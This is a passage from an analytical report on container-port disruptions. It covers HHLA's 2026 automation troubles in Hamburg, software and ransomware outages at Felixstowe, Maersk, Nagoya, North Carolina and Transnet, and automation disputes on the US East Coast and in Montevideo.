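The strikes were about pay. The union Verdi wanted 8.2 percent more for dockworkers, and the port employers' association offered 5.1 percent (Bahnblogstelle's *Warnstreik im Hamburger Hafen*, 2026). In August Verdi called short strikes at six ports, including Hamburg, Bremerhaven and Wilhelmshaven (Radio Hamburg's *Verdi ruft zu Warnstreiks an sechs Seehäfen auf*). The union estimated that about 5,000 people took part (Radio Hamburg's *Warnstreiks in Seehäfen sind beendet*). A 48-hour strike at more than a dozen companies in the port of Hamburg followed in early September (Radio Hamburg's *Verdi ruft zu 48-Stunden-Warnstreik im Hamburger Hafen auf*). Later that month Verdi began a ballot on open-ended strikes, and the employers called for reason and proportionality (dpa-AFX's *Seehäfen warnen vor Eskalation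 im Tarifstreit*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions automation as a demand or a grievance, though coverage of port strikes in some other countries does. Dockworkers at Burchardkai may well have views on the driverless vehicles, but the two sides were negotiating wages for German seaports generally, most of which were not converting a terminal.

The strikes also cannot explain much of the year's decline, because throughput had already fallen by 7.3 percent in the first half, before they began. The Hamburg terminals handled about 17,000 TEU a day in the third quarter of 2025. If the strikes stopped them completely for three days and no ship made up the lost time, that would account for about 50,000 of the 128,000 TEU missing from the third quarter of 2026. Some of that work was probably only delayed. But a queue of ships takes longer to clear at a terminal that is already struggling, so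 the strikes may have hurt HHLA more than they would have in a normal year.

### Rival terminals and neighbouring ports

The other ports faced the same weak regional market, and the German ones had the same winter. HHLA's half-year report gives these figures, except the one for its own first quarter, which comes from its January–March statement:

| | Period in 2026 | Million TEU | Change on 2025 |
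|---|---|---|---|
| HHLA's Hamburg terminals | January–March | 1.37 | −6.6% |
| Port of Hamburg, all terminals | January–March | 2.0 | −1.6% |
| Wilhelmshaven | January–March | 0.44 | +60.7% |
| Bremen ports | January–April | 1.7 | +5.4% |
| HHLA's Hamburg terminals | January–June | 2.79 | −7.3% |
| Rotterdam | January–June | 7.0 | −0.1% |
| Antwerp-Bruges | January–June | 6.8 | −1.5% |

If the port's count and HHLA's are on the same basis, Hamburg's other terminals, chiefly Eurogate's, grew by between 10 and 13 percent in the first quarter while HHLA shrank. All the terminals are on the same river and had the same ice, so something specific to HHLA contributed to the difference, either the service its terminals gave or which shipping lines it had as customers.

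The driverless vehicles at Burchardkai are an unlikely cause of that early gap, because HHLA was still testing them. Construction may have contributed, and the new alliances probably did. Wilhelmshaven gained about 166,000 TEU in the quarter, more than the 98,000 that HHLA lost in Hamburg, and its growth began when the shipping line Hapag-Lloyd arrived. HHLA attributes Bremen's growth to the alliances. These gains are large enough to account for HHLA's whole loss, but nobody has published which services moved from where. The dispute over Los Angeles and Long Beach remains unsettled because the same information is missing there.

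Rotterdam has several automated terminals and still held level over the half-year, so automated equipment in itself does not explain the difference between Hamburg and its neighbours, but converting terminals while they keep working may. There is less to compare for the months since June. Container traffic at Antwerp-Bruges recovered in the third quarter, according to Port Strategy, and the German strikes may have helped by diverting some ships there. A managing director at the port of Hamburg told dpa-AFX that he saw a clear recovery after the miserable start (*Hamburger Hafen hofft nach schlechtem Start auf Erholung*, 2026), but HHLA's quarterly figures do not show a recovery in throughput.

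### How much automation is to blame

HHLA's forecasts offer some evidence that the conversion mattered. When it predicted a significant rise in throughput on 26 March, HHLA already knew about the winter and the alliances, and it expected to make up for the ice later in the year. Its two later cuts to the forecast must therefore have come mostly from things it had not foreseen or had underestimated. In both July and October, it named the automation work as one of the main causes.

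In the first half, the container segment's costs rose by €26 million, or 6.8 percent, although it handled 6.7 percent fewer containers and its revenue was almost unchanged. Depreciation, mainly on new equipment and the vehicle workshop, accounts for about €6 million of the increase. The rest includes higher wages, more expensive fuel and extra dockworkers from the labour pool that the port's employers share. HHLA also says that the modernisation and the introduction of driverless vehicles at Burchardkai reduced productivity and added expense, but it does not put a figure on either. In the second quarter, when there was no ice and no strikes were reported, the segment's costs were still about €11 million higher than a year earlier and its revenue was about €9 million lower.

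None of this isolates the effect of automation. An operator has to pay for wage increases and fuel whether or not its terminal is automated. HHLA also has a reason to prefer the automation explanation to some others, because investors can expect trouble with new equipment to end, whereas a shipping line that has moved to Wilhelmshaven may never come back. Still, blaming its own flagship project is awkward for a company, and HHLA did so three times in 2026. Lost customers and the conversion probably both reduced traffic, in proportions nobody outside HHLA can work out, and the conversion probably accounts for a substantial part of the extra cost.

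Some of that cost, such as the extra shifts from the labour pool, should disappear if the new systems start to run steadily. The depreciation will remain, and HHLA can recover it only by handling more containers or employing fewer people. Neither had happened by mid-2026, when the container segment had 3,116 employees, 1 percent more than at the end of 2025.

### HHLA's case for continuing

Eijsink told shareholders that modernising the terminals remained essential for HHLA's long-term competitiveness. The company expects the work to add capacity and lower costs, and wants to offer the most reliable service in Europe. HHLA concedes that the work places heavy demands on customers and staff.

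HHLA does not mention it, but Burchardkai's conversion is also harder to reverse than Auckland's. Auckland could refit its automated straddle carriers for drivers and reopen the old yard. At Burchardkai, blocks with cranes on rails have already replaced much of the old stacking area, and the new vehicles have no driver's cab. HHLA could stop adding berths to the driverless area, but returning to the old terminal would mean a second conversion.

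Carrying on is still expensive. In the first half of 2026 HHLA spent €100 million more on operations and investment than it took in, and its available cash halved over a year to about €150 million. It paid no dividend for 2025. In November it cut planned investment for 2026 from €430–480 million to €380–430 million, partly because it had changed the timing of automation projects. Slower stages might help if they give engineers time to fix one berth before starting on the next, but they also prolong the period in which two systems share the yard.

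HHLA has not published a crane rate or any other technical target for the new systems. Several signs of recovery would nonetheless be visible from outside:

- Throughput in Hamburg would return to about 1.5 million TEU a quarter, the level of 2025, or would at least grow as fast as at the port's other terminals. The second test is better, because it removes the weather and the state of trade.
- The container segment would earn something like the 9.4 percent of revenue that it earned in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it earned 4 percent.
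- HHLA would stop citing extra labour-pool shifts and productivity losses among its costs. A fall in storage fees would be a good sign too, if it came from containers leaving sooner.
- The new cranes at Altenwerder would leave the stabilisation phase, and the driverless vehicles at Burchardkai would take on further berths without another drop in profit like that of the second quarter.

The first check will come with the full-year 2026 results. To meet its October forecast, HHLA needs an operating profit of between €34 million and €54 million in the last quarter, compared with about €43 million in the same quarter of 2025. In June shareholders voted to transfer the last 5 percent or so of the listed shares to the majority owner, a holding company of the city and the shipping line MSC. Two lawsuits were delaying the transfer at mid-year. Once it takes effect, the shares will leave the stock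 exchange and HHLA may stop publishing quarterly results, which would give outsiders less information.

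## Felixstowe, Maersk and Nagoya: software failures that spread beyond one terminal

Auckland and Hamburg had trouble adding driverless machines to terminals that had to keep working. Software can also halt a port where people drive nearly all the machines. In 2018 a change of terminal operating system slowed Felixstowe, Britain's busiest container port, for months. The year before, malware had disrupted terminals of the Danish shipping group Maersk on three continents. In 2023 an attack on a single system shut the gates of all five container terminals at Nagoya in Japan. Each failure harmed companies that had no part in running the software.

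### Felixstowe: a planned change of system

Hutchison Ports, which runs Felixstowe, switched the port to its own terminal operating system, nGen, on Sunday 10 June 2018. The new system replaced Navis, a product that many terminals buy, according to Container Management's *Maersk transfers service from Felixstowe to London* (2018). Hutchison had planned the change and already ran nGen at 25 of its ports. By Monday there were reports of severe delays and cancellations.

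On Tuesday the port's chief operating officer wrote to customers that the data had transferred successfully but "communication inconsistencies" in the yard were affecting performance. He expected normal operations within 24 to 36 hours, as Port Technology's *New Port of Felixstowe System Causes Delays* reported. Yard drivers take each job from a screen and confirm it once the container is in place, so "communication inconsistencies" presumably means that some jobs or confirmations arrived late, wrongly or not at all. One missing confirmation can send the next driver to a slot the container has already left.

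Hauliers suffered first, with lorries queuing for up to 16 hours, longer than a driver's legal working day. One haulier told The Loadstar that the port was "a total lottery". A driver would be told he was at the wrong terminal, sent to another, and told the same thing there. He then joined a very long queue at customer services, where somebody corrected the record by hand. Nine days after the switch, the freight forwarder Woodland saw little improvement, with hauliers delayed by three to four hours and problems on the rail link too (Freight Business Journal's *Felixstowe hit by IT woes* (2018)).

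Unloading at the quay also slowed, and a source told The Loadstar that it fell for a time to about eight containers an hour. That was perhaps a quarter of the normal rate if the figure was for each crane, and almost a complete stop if it was for the whole port. Some ships anchored to wait for a berth, and the port turned others away.

Shipping lines then moved to protect their schedules. Hamburg Süd switched services to Southampton in less than a week. MSC and Cosco diverted ships, and some lines unloaded cargo bound for Britain at ports on the continent for other ships to bring across. Maersk hired more than 100 extra lorries to serve Felixstowe and the ports it was using instead, according to Port Technology's *Maersk and MSC Try to Soften Felixstowe Port Disruption*. In August the British International Freight Association complained of a "cut-and-run policy", in which ships left before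 the port had finished loading or unloading them (The Maritime Executive, *UK Forwarders Report Continued Disruption at Felixstowe*, 2018). This kept the ships on time, but any export containers they left behind took up space in a yard already in difficulty.

The fault in Felixstowe's yard could also delay importers who used other ports, because ships were diverted to those ports. Maersk sent two services to Liverpool for 12 weeks, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Lorries at Liverpool's container terminal soon faced long delays too, according to Panjiva's *Long Haul Liners Not Loving Liverpool as Maersk’s Felixstowe Woes Head Northwest*.

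The disruption lasted much longer than 36 hours. The Hong Kong line OOCL moved its services to Southampton after more than two months of delays, The Loadstar reported. In November Maersk transferred its AE7 service to London Gateway to reduce the risk of "unexpected disruption". Lloyd's List's *Felixstowe’s ‘minor teething issues’ continue to bite* reported that five months after the software switch, some rerouted services had still not returned and rival ports were benefiting. It also reported signs of improvement and a shortage of hauliers that was making the delays worse.

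Felixstowe's volume fell by 10 percent in the second quarter of 2018, against 2 percent for British ports as a whole, according to Panjiva's *Hutchison Loses Out to DP World as Felixstowe Woes Bite Port Performance*. But the port switched to its new system only three weeks before the quarter ended, and volume had already dropped by 8 percent in the first quarter (Panjiva's *Maersk Faces Felixstowe’s Transatlantic Challenges, Southampton Switch Possible*). If volume was still down 8 percent until 9 June, it would have been down about 17 percent over the last three weeks. The new system would then account for the loss of roughly a tenth of the port's traffic in those weeks, and the rest of the fall would have had other causes. Rail volumes fell by 23 percent, according to Port Technology's *Felixstowe Rail Volumes Down 23% After Port IT Issues*.

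nGen worked elsewhere, which suggests the fault lay in connecting it to Felixstowe's yard. Custom work of this kind makes terminal projects difficult in general. Going back to Navis would have been hard after the first few days because its record of the yard would have been out of date, and staff would have had to locate tens of thousands of containers again.

### Maersk: one network, terminals in many countries

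The NotPetya malware reached Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company, on 27 June 2017. It came through Ukrainian accounting software and spread across the internal networks of companies that used it. The attackers were targeting Ukraine and hit Maersk incidentally. The CIA attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

The attack mainly affected the shipping line, the terminal operator APM Terminals and the freight forwarder Damco, according to IBTimes UK's *'NotPetya' cyberattack cost world's largest shipping operator Maersk $300m*. Maersk contained it the next day but had to shut down multiple systems to do so. Some of these were presumably still clean, so part of the outage was a deliberate choice to protect the rest.

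The shipping line briefly could not accept electronic bookings on its own systems. APM Terminals had trouble at 17 terminals, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Cargo work stopped or slowed severely at Nhava Sheva in India, Rotterdam, Los Angeles, Mobile in Alabama, and Elizabeth in New Jersey. The group's computer network connected these sites, though they had different customers, workforces and machines. APM Terminals ran both a conventional and a fully automated terminal in Rotterdam, while its Los Angeles terminal still relied on drivers.

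The loss of booking data left export containers stranded, because terminal operators could not tell which ship a container was for or whether it had a place on any ship. Some terminals set aside extra storage space for these containers until the data was restored, which worked as long as they had space to spare.

Maersk quickly rebuilt 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications, according to Rankiteo's *A.P. Møller Maersk*. By luck, a power cut at an office in West Africa had disconnected a server holding the directory of the group's users and machines, so the malware never reached it and engineers could rebuild from that copy. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte helped, and Rankiteo's *A P Moller Maersk* (2025) credits Maersk's openness about the attack for some of the outside support.

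Maersk Line told customers on 3 July that recovery was going well (FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*). The company's chairman said the following January that the rebuilding had taken ten days, during which staff handled most of the cargo by hand and volumes dropped by only about 20 percent. Full recovery took three months.

*World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reported that Maersk first put the cost of the cyberattack at $200–300 million, then narrowed it to $250–300 million in November 2017. The same article gives a group loss of $1.5 billion for that quarter, of which the attack can explain at most a fifth. Rankiteo gives a much higher figure of $700 million, excluding lost revenue, from coverage of a 2025 security conference. The two figures might be compatible, since Maersk's chief executive linked the 2017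 cost to business lost in July, but the larger one is third-hand and Maersk's own estimate is safer. An unexpectedly strong recovery in freight rates helped offset the cost, according to FreightWaves' *Maersk*.

Port Economics, Management and Policy puts the worldwide damage at around $10 billion, of which Maersk bore about 3 percent.

### Nagoya: one system for a whole port

Nagoya is Japan's largest port by cargo and accounts for about 10 percent of the country's trade by value, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan’s Nagoya Port Suspends Cargo Operations Following Ransomware Attack*. Its five container terminals share one terminal operating system, the Nagoya United Terminal System, run by the local association of harbour transport companies. The system manages loading, unloading and deliveries, and connects to the cranes and gates at every terminal.

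The best record of what happened comes from Japan's transport ministry (2023), which set up an expert committee to examine the case. Its timeline runs as follows:

- **4 July 2023, 6:30 a.m.** The system failed. All five terminals closed their gates to lorries, but dockworkers went on loading and unloading ships with paper lists.
- **6 July, 7:30 a.m.** Engineers finished restoring the system.
- **6 July, after 3 p.m.** Terminals began to reopen their gates, each as soon as its staff had entered the missing data.
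- **7 July.** Normal working resumed.

The system was down for 49 hours, and lorries waited at least seven and a half hours more while staff entered their paper records. The failure disrupted the schedules of 37 ships and the delivery or collection of an estimated 20,000 containers. That is about three days' normal traffic for a port that handles more than two million containers a year, which is consistent with the gates being completely shut.

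SecurityWeek reported during the outage that all cargo operations were suspended. The ministry's later account is more reliable on this point because the committee interviewed the people who ran the system.

The attackers encrypted data with ransomware and demanded payment to restore the system. The committee thought the attackers had probably come in through a maintenance connection whose security the operators had overlooked. It also criticised gaps in software updates, backups that covered too little and did not go back far enough, and the lack of any procedure for a system failure. It praised the recovery within two and a half days and the decision to keep working ships by hand.

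The effects reached factories. Toyota, which imports and exports through Nagoya, planned to suspend a packaging line for export parts on Friday 7 July, according to BeyondMachines. The port returned to normal that day, but the parts had been held up for more than two days, and a packaging line with no room for finished parts has to stop even if the port has reopened.

In its interim recommendations, the committee mostly asked terminals to take ordinary precautions, such as naming a person responsible for security, keeping better backups, and writing and rehearsing a continuity plan. In October 2023 the ministry passed these recommendations to port companies throughout Japan.

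### North Carolina and South Africa, 2026

On 4 August 2026 hackers broke into the IT system of North Carolina Ports, which runs seaports at Wilmington and Morehead City and an inland terminal at Charlotte. Greig reported in *Cyberattack on North Carolina Ports ‘contained’ as Coast Guard, state officials investigate* that staff at all three sites switched to manual processing. The gates opened late the next day, and the authority warned lorry drivers to expect delays. Antipov (2026) reported in *Кибератака на порты в США может замедлить поставки для 70% промышленности страны* that ships kept to their schedules and the gates were back to normal hours by the end of the week. The authority did not say what kind of attack it was or whether any deliveries missed their deadlines.

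Transnet Port Terminals, the South African state company that runs most of the country's container terminals, had a worse disruption in December. On the afternoon of Friday 4 December it detected malicious software in Navis, the same make of terminal operating system that Felixstowe had given up, and took the system offline as a precaution. Cargo handling was still disrupted at five terminals on Sunday, when the company declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of events beyond its control (allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026)). Press reports named terminals in Durban, Cape Town, Ngqura and Gqeberha. ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026) wrongly puts all five in Durban.

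By Monday engineers had recovered Navis, and Transnet planned to bring terminals back two at a time. On Tuesday all the terminals were handling ships again, at about 70 percent of capacity, according to SAnews' *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (2026). The links to customers' and other outside systems were still down, and force majeure remained in effect. Transnet says it has detected no compromise of its data. As of 8 December it had not identified the source of the software.

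One terminal in Durban, the privately run Durban Gateway Terminal, kept operating. *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident* (Malinga, 2026) quotes Transnet as saying that the terminal runs on "its own standalone systems".

### What the terminals shared

The five cases compare as follows:

| Case | Shared software | How people kept working | Time to restore it | Later effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
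| Maersk, 2017 | A company-wide network | Bookings and cargo by hand; extra storage space | About 10 days; 3 months in full | Lower volumes for a couple of weeks in July |
| Felixstowe, 2018 | One operating system for the port | Corrections at a service desk; ships diverted | Problems persisted after 5 months | Some services had not returned after 5 months |
| Nagoya, 2023 | One operating system for five terminals | Ships on paper; gates shut | 49 hours | Normal working a day later; a Toyota line due to stop |
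| North Carolina, 2026 | One authority's IT system | Gates and cargo by hand | Normal gate hours within the week | None reported |
| Transnet, 2026 | Navis, across five terminals | Refrigerated containers first; special arrangements with customers | About 3 days | 70 percent of capacity on the fifth day |

Terminals can use the same product without sharing a failure. Hutchison had nGen at 25 ports, but the reports of delays in 2018 concern only Felixstowe. None of the reports on Transnet mentions trouble at other companies that use Navis. The failures spread where terminals depended on the same servers or network, or were run by a company that had to switch everything off at once. Maersk and Transnet turned off systems to stop the malware, and this spread the outage to terminals that the malware might never have reached.

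Durban Gateway is the clearest evidence for keeping systems separate, because it kept working while an attack disrupted other terminals in the same port. It shows only that separate systems limit how far one attack can reach. They do not make an attack less likely, and five terminals with five systems would need five teams to secure them. A shared system also has advantages. At Nagoya one repair brought back every terminal, and hauliers who visit several terminals deal with a single set of records. But when a port's only system fails, ships can't be sent to the terminal next door, which is the usual remedy.

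These are also the cases that reached the news. Attacks that staff contain within a few hours rarely do, so the list probably makes attacks on ports look more damaging than they usually are. Nobody can properly correct for this in the United States, because the Coast Guard does not keep accurate records of incidents, according to a GAO review of maritime cybersecurity.

### Why the backlog outlasts the fault

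A terminal can clear a backlog only with capacity it doesn't need for new arrivals. If it normally uses a share *u* of its capacity and stops completely for *T* days, the backlog is *u* × *T* days of full-speed work. After restarting, the terminal has a share 1 − *u* to spare, so clearing the backlog takes *T* × *u* / (1 − *u*) days.

After a stoppage of two and a half days, a terminal that normally uses 60 percent of its capacity needs just under four days to catch up. At 80 percent it needs ten days, and at 90 percent more than three weeks. These figures assume that no cargo goes elsewhere and that the terminal restarts at full speed, which it seldom does.

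Transnet's position on 8 December is an example. A terminal at 70 percent of capacity reduces its backlog only if new cargo takes up less than 70 percent, and South Africa's ports had been slow for months. *Inside the Transnet hack* (Munks, 2026) describes a major slowdown that had already outraged the freight sector. Noëlle Van der Waag-Cowling, a cybersecurity researcher at Stellenbosch University, said the company would have to reconnect its services while untangling "a massive pileup of containers". It was the Christmas season, and Malinga reports that she warned that retailers were waiting for stock and that agricultural exports could suffer.

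Nagoya seems to have recovered much faster than the formula would suggest for a busy port, probably mainly because ships kept unloading and the yard absorbed the containers for two days while lorries stayed away. Also, "normal working" on 7 July means that the gates ran as usual, but hauliers may well have spent several more days collecting late containers.

Felixstowe had the opposite problem, a long partial slowdown. Suppose a port normally uses 85 percent of its capacity, then loses a quarter of its total capacity. It can now do 75 units of work for every 85 that arrive. After 60 days it is six full days of work behind, and with 15 percent to spare after the repair it needs another 40 days to catch up. In practice ships go elsewhere before the queue gets that long, as they did in 2018. Diversion relieves the first port but uses up spare capacity at the others. Transport companies had also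 arranged lorries, trains and warehouse space around Felixstowe, and they had to rearrange them for each diverted ship.

### Working without the system

Dockworkers at Nagoya could manage the loading and unloading of ships on paper, but they could not handle lorries that way. A ship's plan lists every container and its position, and the cranes go through it in a known sequence, so a few people with printed lists can keep up. Lorries arrive in no particular order, each for one container out of thousands. Before a container can leave, somebody must check where it is, whether customs has cleared it and whether the haulier may take it.

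Lower volume is probably also part of the reason North Carolina could process lorries by hand while Nagoya shut its gates. Wilmington has a little over 5,000 gate moves in a normal week, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*, or about 1,000 per working day. Nagoya's gates would have handled six or seven times as many.

Staff also had to enter every container moved on paper into the system before it could safely issue new instructions. At Nagoya, this delayed gate operations after the software was already working. To restart faster, an operator could prepare for this step, for example with a standard form that matches the database.

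A system that half works may be harder to manage than one that has failed completely. At Nagoya the system was down, so nobody had to decide whether to trust it. At Felixstowe the port reported that the new system was operational, and drivers' only fallback was a customer service desk that corrected one record at a time. Switching the whole port to paper would have meant stopping all lorries, which looked worse than a delay that managers expected to end in 36 hours. A short closure to check the yard might have been less disruptive, but nobody has published the data that would show this.

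The Nagoya committee's findings also leave some doubt about how far to rely on improvised fallbacks. The port had no written procedure for a system failure, but its dockworkers kept 49 hours of ship work going because they knew the job. A terminal that has not worked by hand for ten years might not manage this. Terminals could gradually lose the skill of working without software, in the same way that Auckland ran short of drivers before its new system was ready.

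### Who paid

In all these cases much of the cost fell on firms that could not have prevented the fault. At Felixstowe hauliers lost working days queuing, Maersk paid for extra lorries, and importers waited for goods in the wrong port. Hutchison also lost money when services moved to its rival DP World, but it did not compensate each haulier's loss. There seems to be no public total of the losses at Felixstowe, and one would be hard to calculate because hundreds of small firms each lost a little.

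Maersk was an exception because it owned the shipping line, many of the terminals and the network that failed. It bore a large cost itself, so it had strong reason to rebuild quickly and improve its security afterwards. Its customers still had containers stranded on the quay.

Force majeure moves costs in the other direction. When Transnet invoked the clause, it told customers that it might not owe them anything for the delay. That is reasonable if the event was beyond its control, but nobody outside the company can judge this yet, because it has not said how the software got in. The question is fair, since the committee at Nagoya concluded that the operators there had overlooked weaknesses they could have fixed. Transnet also declared force majeure after a ransomware attack in July 2021, which forced the same ports to process cargo by hand. If a company can use the clause each time, the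 people best placed to prevent the next attack bear less of its cost.

### Terminals with drivers depend on software too

Most of these terminals were not fully automated. People drove the yard machines at Felixstowe, in North Carolina and at Transnet's terminals. The main exceptions were a driverless APM Terminals site in Rotterdam and one of Nagoya's five terminals, on the south side of Tobishima pier, which uses automated guided vehicles. These disruptions should not be counted as failures of automated cranes or vehicles.

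These cases still belong in the record of port automation, because planning had been automated long before. A driver cannot find one container among tens of thousands without the terminal operating system. When the yard record, the bookings and the gate all depend on one program, the port is tightly coupled to it, whether or not people drive the machines. Dependence on shared software is therefore enough to spread a failure from one terminal to others, and to hauliers, factories and other ports.

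Driverless machines probably make such a failure harder to work around. Nagoya's fallback needed people who could climb into a machine and follow a printed list. An automated guided vehicle has no cab, and an automated yard crane needs commands from the control software or from an operator at a remote desk, which may be on the same network. The ministry's account covers Nagoya's five terminals together, so it doesn't show whether the one with driverless vehicles kept pace with the other four during the outage. That comparison would be useful because the same outage hit both kinds of terminal at the same minute.

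## Strikes over automation on the US East Coast and in Montevideo

The failures at Felixstowe and Nagoya started in software, but workers can halt a terminal just as completely by refusing to work. Two recent disputes were partly about who decides when to introduce new machines and software. On the US East and Gulf coasts, the dockworkers' union and the employers agreed on rules for new technology after a three-day strike. In Montevideo, the operator introduced new software first and then spent a year in conflict with its workers.

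### The East Coast strike of October 2024

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It has opposed automation more strongly than the ILWU, the separate West Coast union. Shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations bargain with the ILA jointly as the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX).

The West Coast contract, as quoted in PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), protects the employers' right "to change methods of work to utilize labor-saving devices". East Coast employers gave up much of that right in 2018. FreightWaves reported that year that their new contract would rule out fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning any "devoid of human interaction".

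As the 2018 contract neared its end, the union sought stronger limits on automation. In a 2023 speech, its president, Harold Daggett, played a video that put the jobs lost to automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach at about 600, close to the union-funded estimate, S&P Global (2023) reported. The ILA then declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation in any port operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. In June 2024 it broke off talks because of a gate system in Mobile, Alabama, that let lorries through without ILA workers.

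Dockworkers struck along the whole coast on 1 October 2024. After three days they went back to work with a tentative agreement on pay, and both sides extended the old contract to 15 January 2025 to settle the rest (Schuler, 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*). The raise is 62 percent over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, and takes the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour.

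The strike won the union its wage increase, but automation remained the main unresolved issue. The union got its terms on technology later, while employers faced the threat of a second strike. The union also had political help from Donald Trump, then president-elect, who met its leaders in December and spoke out against port automation. The two sides reached a deal in January, and nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved it in February, according to the union's statement, ILA (2025).

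### What the contract bans, allows and requires

The rules on technology are in Article XI of USMX's *Master Contract* and last until 30 September 2030.

| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated quay cranes | Banned at every port |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | May continue with their present staffing |
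| New yard cranes | Allowed, including by remote control, if a union operator controls the moves to and from ships and lorries; at least one operator per crane when the terminal serves both at once |
| Other new technology that affects jobs, including software | Allowed after agreement on staffing, or after arbitration; no purchase before then |
| Minor technology that leaves jobs, staffing and hours unchanged | Allowed if the union and employer heads of a joint committee both agree |

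The ban on full automation covers less than its name suggests. Even the most automated terminals have people at remote desks who handle exceptions, so hardly any terminal is literally devoid of human interaction. The ban probably covers driverless vehicles, since nobody steers them. An operator might still argue that rescuing a stuck vehicle counts as human interaction, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

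The staffing rule for yard cranes may cost employers more. Where the cranes run by themselves, each needs a person only for the last few inches above a lorry, so one person at a remote desk can help several in turn. If one person could cover four cranes, a terminal with 20 new ones would need only five operators per shift, but the contract requires 20 whenever the terminal serves ships and lorries at the same time. The employer still gains space, and the contract expressly lets terminals "densify and grow" with these cranes.

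An appendix to the contract defends the rule by arguing that people with cameras, alignment guides and controls that stop the load from swinging can work in stacks with two-inch gaps as precisely as automated cranes can, but it gives no measurements. The contract does not set staffing levels for all hours. When a terminal is working only ships, local negotiators set the staffing, subject to approval from both national bodies. It gives no figure for hours when the terminal serves only lorries, or when the cranes only rearrange the stacks for the next day.

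For most other technology, the employer has to notify a joint New Technology Committee and the local union in writing before buying anything. In the letter, the employer must describe the effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, propose staffing levels, and certify that it has not yet made the purchase. Local negotiators then have 120 days to reach agreement. If they don't, the committee has 30 days to resolve the open issues and another 30 to send them to an arbitrator, who must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. A contested change therefore takes about seven months, plus the time the hearing takes.

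These steps apply to software too. Another article reserves the clerical work of locating containers in the yard, including the computer work, for union members. If a new terminal operating system changed anybody's job, an East Coast operator would probably have to complete the whole procedure before introducing it. Supply Chain Dive reported that Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice-president, counted earlier consultation among the gains.

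The union can also ask for an audit, in which an outside auditor chosen by both sides checks whether the technology performs as the employer said it would. An operator that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, which is small compared with the cost of an automated terminal. As a stronger penalty, the union may withhold labour from an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation, and the contract exempts this from its no-strike clause.

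Employers also gained from the contract. The arbitrator's decision is binding, so the union can delay a new system and bargain over its staffing, but it cannot block one permanently unless the contract bans it outright. Daggett's claim of "full protections against automation" overstates the result for a union that had rejected even semi-automation. Fortune (2025) quoted an assessment that the contract "opens the door a little more" for technology, which seems fair. Article XI requires agreement on staffing and sets a minimum for new yard cranes, but it does not generally require ports to hire new workers when they modernise, contrary to Fortune's report.

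### The contract in its first two years

There seems to be no public record of any arbitration, audit or fine under Article XI up to late 2026, so people outside the industry can't tell how often operators have used the procedure or how arbitrators interpret it. The pay terms have taken effect on a fixed schedule. The top basic rate rose to $54 an hour on 1 October 2026, which increases the amount an employer saves on each job that a machine replaces.

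Both sides have also promised to develop a verifiable system for auditing the jobs that technology creates. All the ports had to send payroll data, including hours worked, to a shared database by October 2025. A joint committee controls access and keeps the data confidential. If the committee released the hours for each terminal, researchers could study the effects of new yard cranes with better records than either side used in California.

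The contract gives the employers six years without coast-wide strikes, apart from the exceptions it allows. Melissa Atkins, an employment lawyer, told Supply Chain Dive that conflict over automation and AI would not go away. The current rules expire with the contract, so the next negotiations will probably reopen them.

### Montevideo: a new program and an expired agreement

Terminal Cuenca del Plata (TCP) is the only dedicated container terminal in Montevideo. The Belgian company Katoen Natie owns 80 percent of it, and Uruguay's port authority owns the rest. It employs 550 people and handles 70 percent of the port's containers (Ward, 2026, *A fragile peace in Uruguay*). A smaller company, Montecon, handles the other 30 percent at public berths.

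On 30 September 2025, after its collective agreement with the dockworkers had expired, TCP announced that it was starting up Navis N4, a terminal operating system of the same make as the one Transnet uses in South Africa. El Cronista's *Buques comienzan a cancelar escalas por conflicto en el puerto de Montevideo* reports that the dockworkers' union, Supra, told them the company wanted the program to remove idle time and get more work out of each person. Supra would accept Navis if the working day fell from eight hours to six on full pay. That would cut hours by 25 percent and raise hourly pay by a third, though Ward calls it the equivalent of a 25 percent raise.

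The dockworkers stopped work for at least seven days. TCP closed to lorries, and ONE, Maersk and MSC ships went to Buenos Aires instead of Montevideo. Some still carried Uruguayan imports, which they were going to unload in Brazil. The government arranged a ten-day truce, but on 19 October the terminal was at a standstill again after talks with two ministers failed (Prensa Latina's *Strike affects operations at the port of Montevideo* (2025)).

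### The union's account

Álvaro Reinaldo, Supra's president, said the union had been warning about the program since 2024 because it would eliminate job categories and posts (Prensa Latina, *Conflict persists at the port of Montevideo*, 2025). The union said it did not oppose new technology, but that the collective bargaining law required the company to negotiate its introduction. It added that one section of the company had worked six-hour days for 15 years. The head of the port authority, Jorge Gandini, was surprised, because other terminals used the same technology without trouble. Worldports' *Logistics crisis in Montevideo due to union conflict* reports both positions and says the system put no jobs at risk in the short term.

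Both sides may have been right, because they were talking about different things. A new terminal operating system does not replace any drivers on its first day. But if it removes dead time, the terminal can move the same cargo in fewer shifts, which matters a great deal to workers paid by the day.

*Navegar es preciso*, an article in Brecha by the researcher Nicolás Marrero, helps to explain why days of work became the central issue. The daily rate for stevedores in Uruguay rose 72 percent faster than inflation between 2006 and 2025, but their work is irregular, and in early 2025 more than half of them had jobs without social security contributions. Marrero works on a project that Supra and the national union federation's research institute run jointly, though the contributions figure comes from the official household survey. That figure covers stevedores in general, and TCP's staff were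 better off, with 21 days' pay a month guaranteed by August 2026.

### From software to guaranteed days

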